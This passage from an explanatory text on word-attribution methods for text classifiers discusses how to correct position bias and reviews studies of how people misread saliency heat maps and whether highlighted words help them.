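The model may treat both positions alike while the method adds 1.0 to the first word's score. The true contributions are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the subtraction correctly ranks "great" highest. Alternatively, the method may be accurate and the model may give triple weight to the first position. The true contributions are then 1.5 and 1.0, and the subtraction wrongly ranks the first word below "great". The scores, averages and corrected values are identical in both cases, so no amount of scrambled text can distinguish them.

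Subtracting averages also fails to remove a bias that multiplies scores. If scores range from 0 to 3 at the first position and from 0 to 1 elsewhere, subtracting the averages of 1.5 and 0.5 leaves ranges of ±1.5 and ±0.5. Both averages are now zero, but the first position will still have the largest absolute score most of the time.

Subtracting each word's average score is even riskier, because it would nearly erase the scores of the words that the model uses most consistently. If "dreadful" nearly always scores −0.8 because a film-review classifier has learned to associate it with negative reviews, subtracting its average leaves almost nothing. Scrambling the text doesn't help, since a classifier that relies on single words will react to "dreadful" wherever it appears.

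The averages could instead come from a model trained on random labels, which has no such knowledge to erase. But that is a different model, and its biases depend on the seed and on the texts. On ModernBERT, for example, the vanilla gradient's position bias was very strong for periods and commas but almost absent for unique punctuation marks. Someone correcting ModernBERT's scores on film reviews would have no reason to choose one of these profiles over the other.

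The swap test suggested earlier for the period-comma data could also separate the two explanations for the table, if each word in the scrambled texts is replaced in turn with a random one. If the model gives triple weight to the first position, replacements there will change the output three times as much as elsewhere. A correction should subtract only the part of a skew that these changes don't account for. With 1,000 texts of twenty tokens, the test takes about 21,000 runs, which is little computation for a model the size of BERT. Because it changes only one word at a time, redundant words could make a position look less important than it is.

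A correction could be tested fairly by planting cues in the text used to train two models. In the first, the cue determines the label wherever it appears. In the second, it determines the label only when it appears in the first half of the text, and it appears at random in the second half. A good correction would give the cue similar scores at all positions in the first model and preserve the difference between the halves in the second.

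## How people read highlighted words

Even an accurate score can mislead if people misread the colour that displays it. Schuff and colleagues tested this by showing people sentences with coloured words and asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word had been to the model. In their first study, 50 crowdworkers each rated one word in each of 150 short English review sentences. The researchers presented the task as sentiment classification, but the scores behind the colours were random, so no rating could be right or wrong. They tested whether words of the same colour got different ratings.

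A second study repeated this with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. In a third, 60 people saw Integrated Gradients (IG) scores for English reviews.

The statistical model places each rating on a continuous hidden scale, which estimated thresholds divide into the seven answers. A word's place on that scale is a sum of curves, one for each property:

$$g = f_1(\text{score}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{word position}) + \dots + b_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

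The last two terms account for differences between participants and between sentences. Additional terms cover pairs of properties, such as score and word length.

### Same colour, different ratings

The colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but word length also had a significant effect in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they levelled off at about 15 letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which could explain the rise but not the fall.

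A word's place in the sentence mattered only in the German study (*p* = 0.0002). In the two English studies, the *p*-values for the ordinary heat map were 0.79 and 0.98.

Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings in the first study. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answer the easier question of which words they would find important themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter.

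The results for word length are curves and significance tests rather than a single effect size, but the German study gives effect sizes for some other properties. Its rating thresholds are about 1.7 units apart on average, so the 0.41 units added by a capital first letter equal about a quarter of a step on the rating scale. Time expressions such as "today" were rated about one step higher than punctuation marks of the same colour, while articles and other determiners did not differ significantly from punctuation. These readers therefore had their own lexical bias, against the kinds of token that attribution methods are often accused of favouring.

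### Bars and adjusted colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study. One replaced the colours with vertical bars of equal width, so long words no longer got larger marks. The other adjusted the colours, using the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word would seem. If a word would seem more important than a fixed reference word with the same score, the software made its colour paler. Otherwise, it made the colour stronger.

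The table gives the *p*-values for each display, where a small value is evidence that the property distorted the ratings.

| Property | Heat map | Bars | Adjusted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | <0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Word position | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Word frequency | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | <0.0001 |
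| Sentiment of the word | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| Number of sentences already seen | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The bars removed the effect of word length, as intended. They may have introduced an effect of position, although with this many tests a *p*-value of 0.02 could easily be chance.

The evidence for the adjusted colours is weaker. Ratings no longer drifted as people saw more sentences, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but the drift was not significant for the ordinary heat map in this study either. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length and sentiment now distorted them too. The correction was fitted to one group of readers and to random scores, so it may not carry over to other readers and real scores.

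### The effect of neighbouring words

A strong colour on one word might change how people read the colour on the next, as with "New" and "York". In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and occurred together unusually often.

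With random scores, a strongly coloured left neighbour in the same phrase made a moderately coloured word seem more important (*p* = 0.038), but a right neighbour had no significant effect (*p* = 0.58). Neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast, with good evidence for left neighbours (*p* = 0.002) and weak evidence for right neighbours (*p* = 0.049).

With SHAP values, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect (*p* = 0.01). Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, while random scores do not. Both experiments indicate that neighbours can matter, but their results differ on which ones, so nobody could yet build a reliable correction from them.

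Both experiments also confirmed the effect of word length. Neither found a significant effect of word position, but the analysis left out ratings of the first and last words because these have a neighbour on only one side. The analysis therefore can't show whether people misread the first word, the word that matters most for position bias.

### Do highlights help people?

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a direct test in which people predict a model's output, first without an explanation and then with one. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, they see the explanation for one text and predict the output for an altered version of that text.

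Several recent papers replace human readers with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this because the resulting scores correlate with people's judgements of usefulness. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that attributions for whole sentences helped the predicting model more than the other attributions it compared, including those for single tokens. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer from the question alone. A language model that receives attribution scores as text also sees no colours, so it can't reproduce the distortions that human readers show.

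Studies with people have measured other outcomes, and their results conflict. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 suggested an answer, which was right in 80% of the tasks, and in some conditions it also highlighted parts of the text. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors were right 70.3% of the time without them and 70.7% with them, and the others 74.2% and 76.2%. With highlights, the time per task nearly doubled, from about 6 seconds to 11 for tutors and from 7 to 13 for the others.

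In *HoT* (2025), by contrast, highlights helped people check a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading problems about 15 seconds faster. A highlight can save time finding the relevant fact in a long problem, whereas a tutor's short remark is quick to read anyway. The highlights also made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, which raises overall accuracy if most answers are right but can lower it if many are wrong. In both studies a language model wrote the highlights, so they are not attributions and provide little evidence about any bias in IG or LIME.

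*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for some of the conflict. It reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but hardly improved their judgements of sentiment. In the sentiment task, the explanations added little to what people already knew, since someone judging a film review can see the word "great" without a highlight.

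People's preferences are also a poor guide to the best display. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts classify 200 articles each, with highlights based on attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated background colours 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.75. Bars were also the least popular display for the other types of article, even though Schuff and colleagues found that bars removed the word-length effect. A display can be accurate but unpleasant to use. Only five experts took part, so their preference may not be general.

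### When the method's bias meets the reader's

Nobody seems to have measured a method's bias and its readers' biases in the same experiment. Schuff and colleagues showed people real IG scores but did not check whether those scores were faithful to the model. The following example therefore uses invented numbers.

Suppose a negative film review begins with either "A" or "Honestly" and later contains "dull". The first word contributes 0.10 to the output and "dull" contributes 0.45, but the attribution method adds 0.40 to the first word's score, raising it to 0.50. Suppose also that readers perceive the score of a one-letter word as 0.10 lower than shown, perceive that of an eight-letter word as 0.10 higher, and read the score of "dull" correctly. They would then rank "dull" above "A", which they perceive as 0.40, but below "Honestly", which they perceive as 0.60.

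| First word | True contribution | Score shown | Score as read | "dull" as read | Seems more important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | "dull" |
| "Honestly" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | "Honestly" |

The two distortions partly cancel for "A", so the reader ends up with the right order. They add up for "Honestly", so the reader's impression is less accurate than the heat map.

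If the method is instead accurate and the model really does rely on the first word, which contributes 0.50, the heat map and the reader's interpretation of it stay the same, but ranking "dull" above "A" is now wrong. A reader's habit of discounting short words can therefore compensate for a bias in the method, but it can equally well hide the model's real reliance on them. Similarly, doubting a red full stop is reasonable if the method tends to favour punctuation, but a mistake if the model is a detector of machine-written text that depends on punctuation.

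Readers' treatment of position could strengthen or weaken a method's position bias, and the evidence is too inconsistent to say which is more likely. Capital letters may matter more, because nearly every sentence starts with one. If capitals generally raise ratings, as they did in the German study, readers would add to any bias a method has towards the first word. But the first English study found no significant effect of capitals.

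Researchers could measure the attribution method's error and the readers' error in the same experiment. They would put a known cue at random places in a text, show people the resulting heat maps and ask them to rate each word's importance. The method's error would be the difference between its scores and the cue's measured effect, and the readers' error would be the difference between their ratings and those scores.

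### Three reasons for looking at a highlight

Someone who wants to understand one decision can treat a strong highlight as a prediction that changing the word would change the output, then test it by replacing the word and running the model again. Small differences in shade aren't enough to rank words by importance, because the effect of a word's length or neighbours on its shade could be larger. Attribution methods often disagree on the same input, so it helps to check whether a second method highlights the same word. A pale word may still matter, since the method may have credited its influence to neighbouring words.

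Someone looking for a spurious cue across a dataset can have software list the words that most often score highest, so readers' misperceptions don't affect the count. The attribution method's bias still does, and adding more texts doesn't average it out. For example, a method that over-scores the first word will put "The" near the top of the list for any dataset where many texts begin with it. The words on the list are therefore only candidates, and each needs a test that doesn't use attributions.

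*UNMASK* (2026) describes such a test. If a cue goes with the label "positive", the test uses texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. A model that relies on the cue should wrongly predict "positive" more often for these texts than for texts without the cue. Suppose it does so for 60 of 200 texts with the cue and 20 of 200 without it. The difference is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Other words that often appear with the cue could still be responsible, so cues that pass go on to a second test, which changes the cue itself. The first test uses the training data, so it may miss a cue if the model has memorised the correct labels.

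Justifying a decision to the person it affects is the most demanding use of a highlight. Suppose a classifier rejects a job application and the software highlights "part-time". The applicant may conclude that the word was the reason, that it was a legitimate reason, and that the application would have succeeded without it. The highlight alone supports none of these conclusions. If deleting the word raises the probability of acceptance from 0.10 to 0.15, the highlight may be faithful, but the application would still have been rejected. The applicant would learn more from being told which changes to the application had been tested and found to reverse the decision.

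Explanations in ordinary language are easier to understand but can be even less informative about the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal et al., 2026) compared word highlights with written explanations of why a product review looked fake. The 166 participants found the written ones more understandable, satisfying and persuasive. However, these came from a language model instructed to make its own judgment of the review, using cues that people associate with fake reviews, and then to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The ratings therefore measure plausibility. If a separate classifier had made the decision, its reasons could have been entirely different, and someone contesting the decision would then be arguing against the wrong ones.
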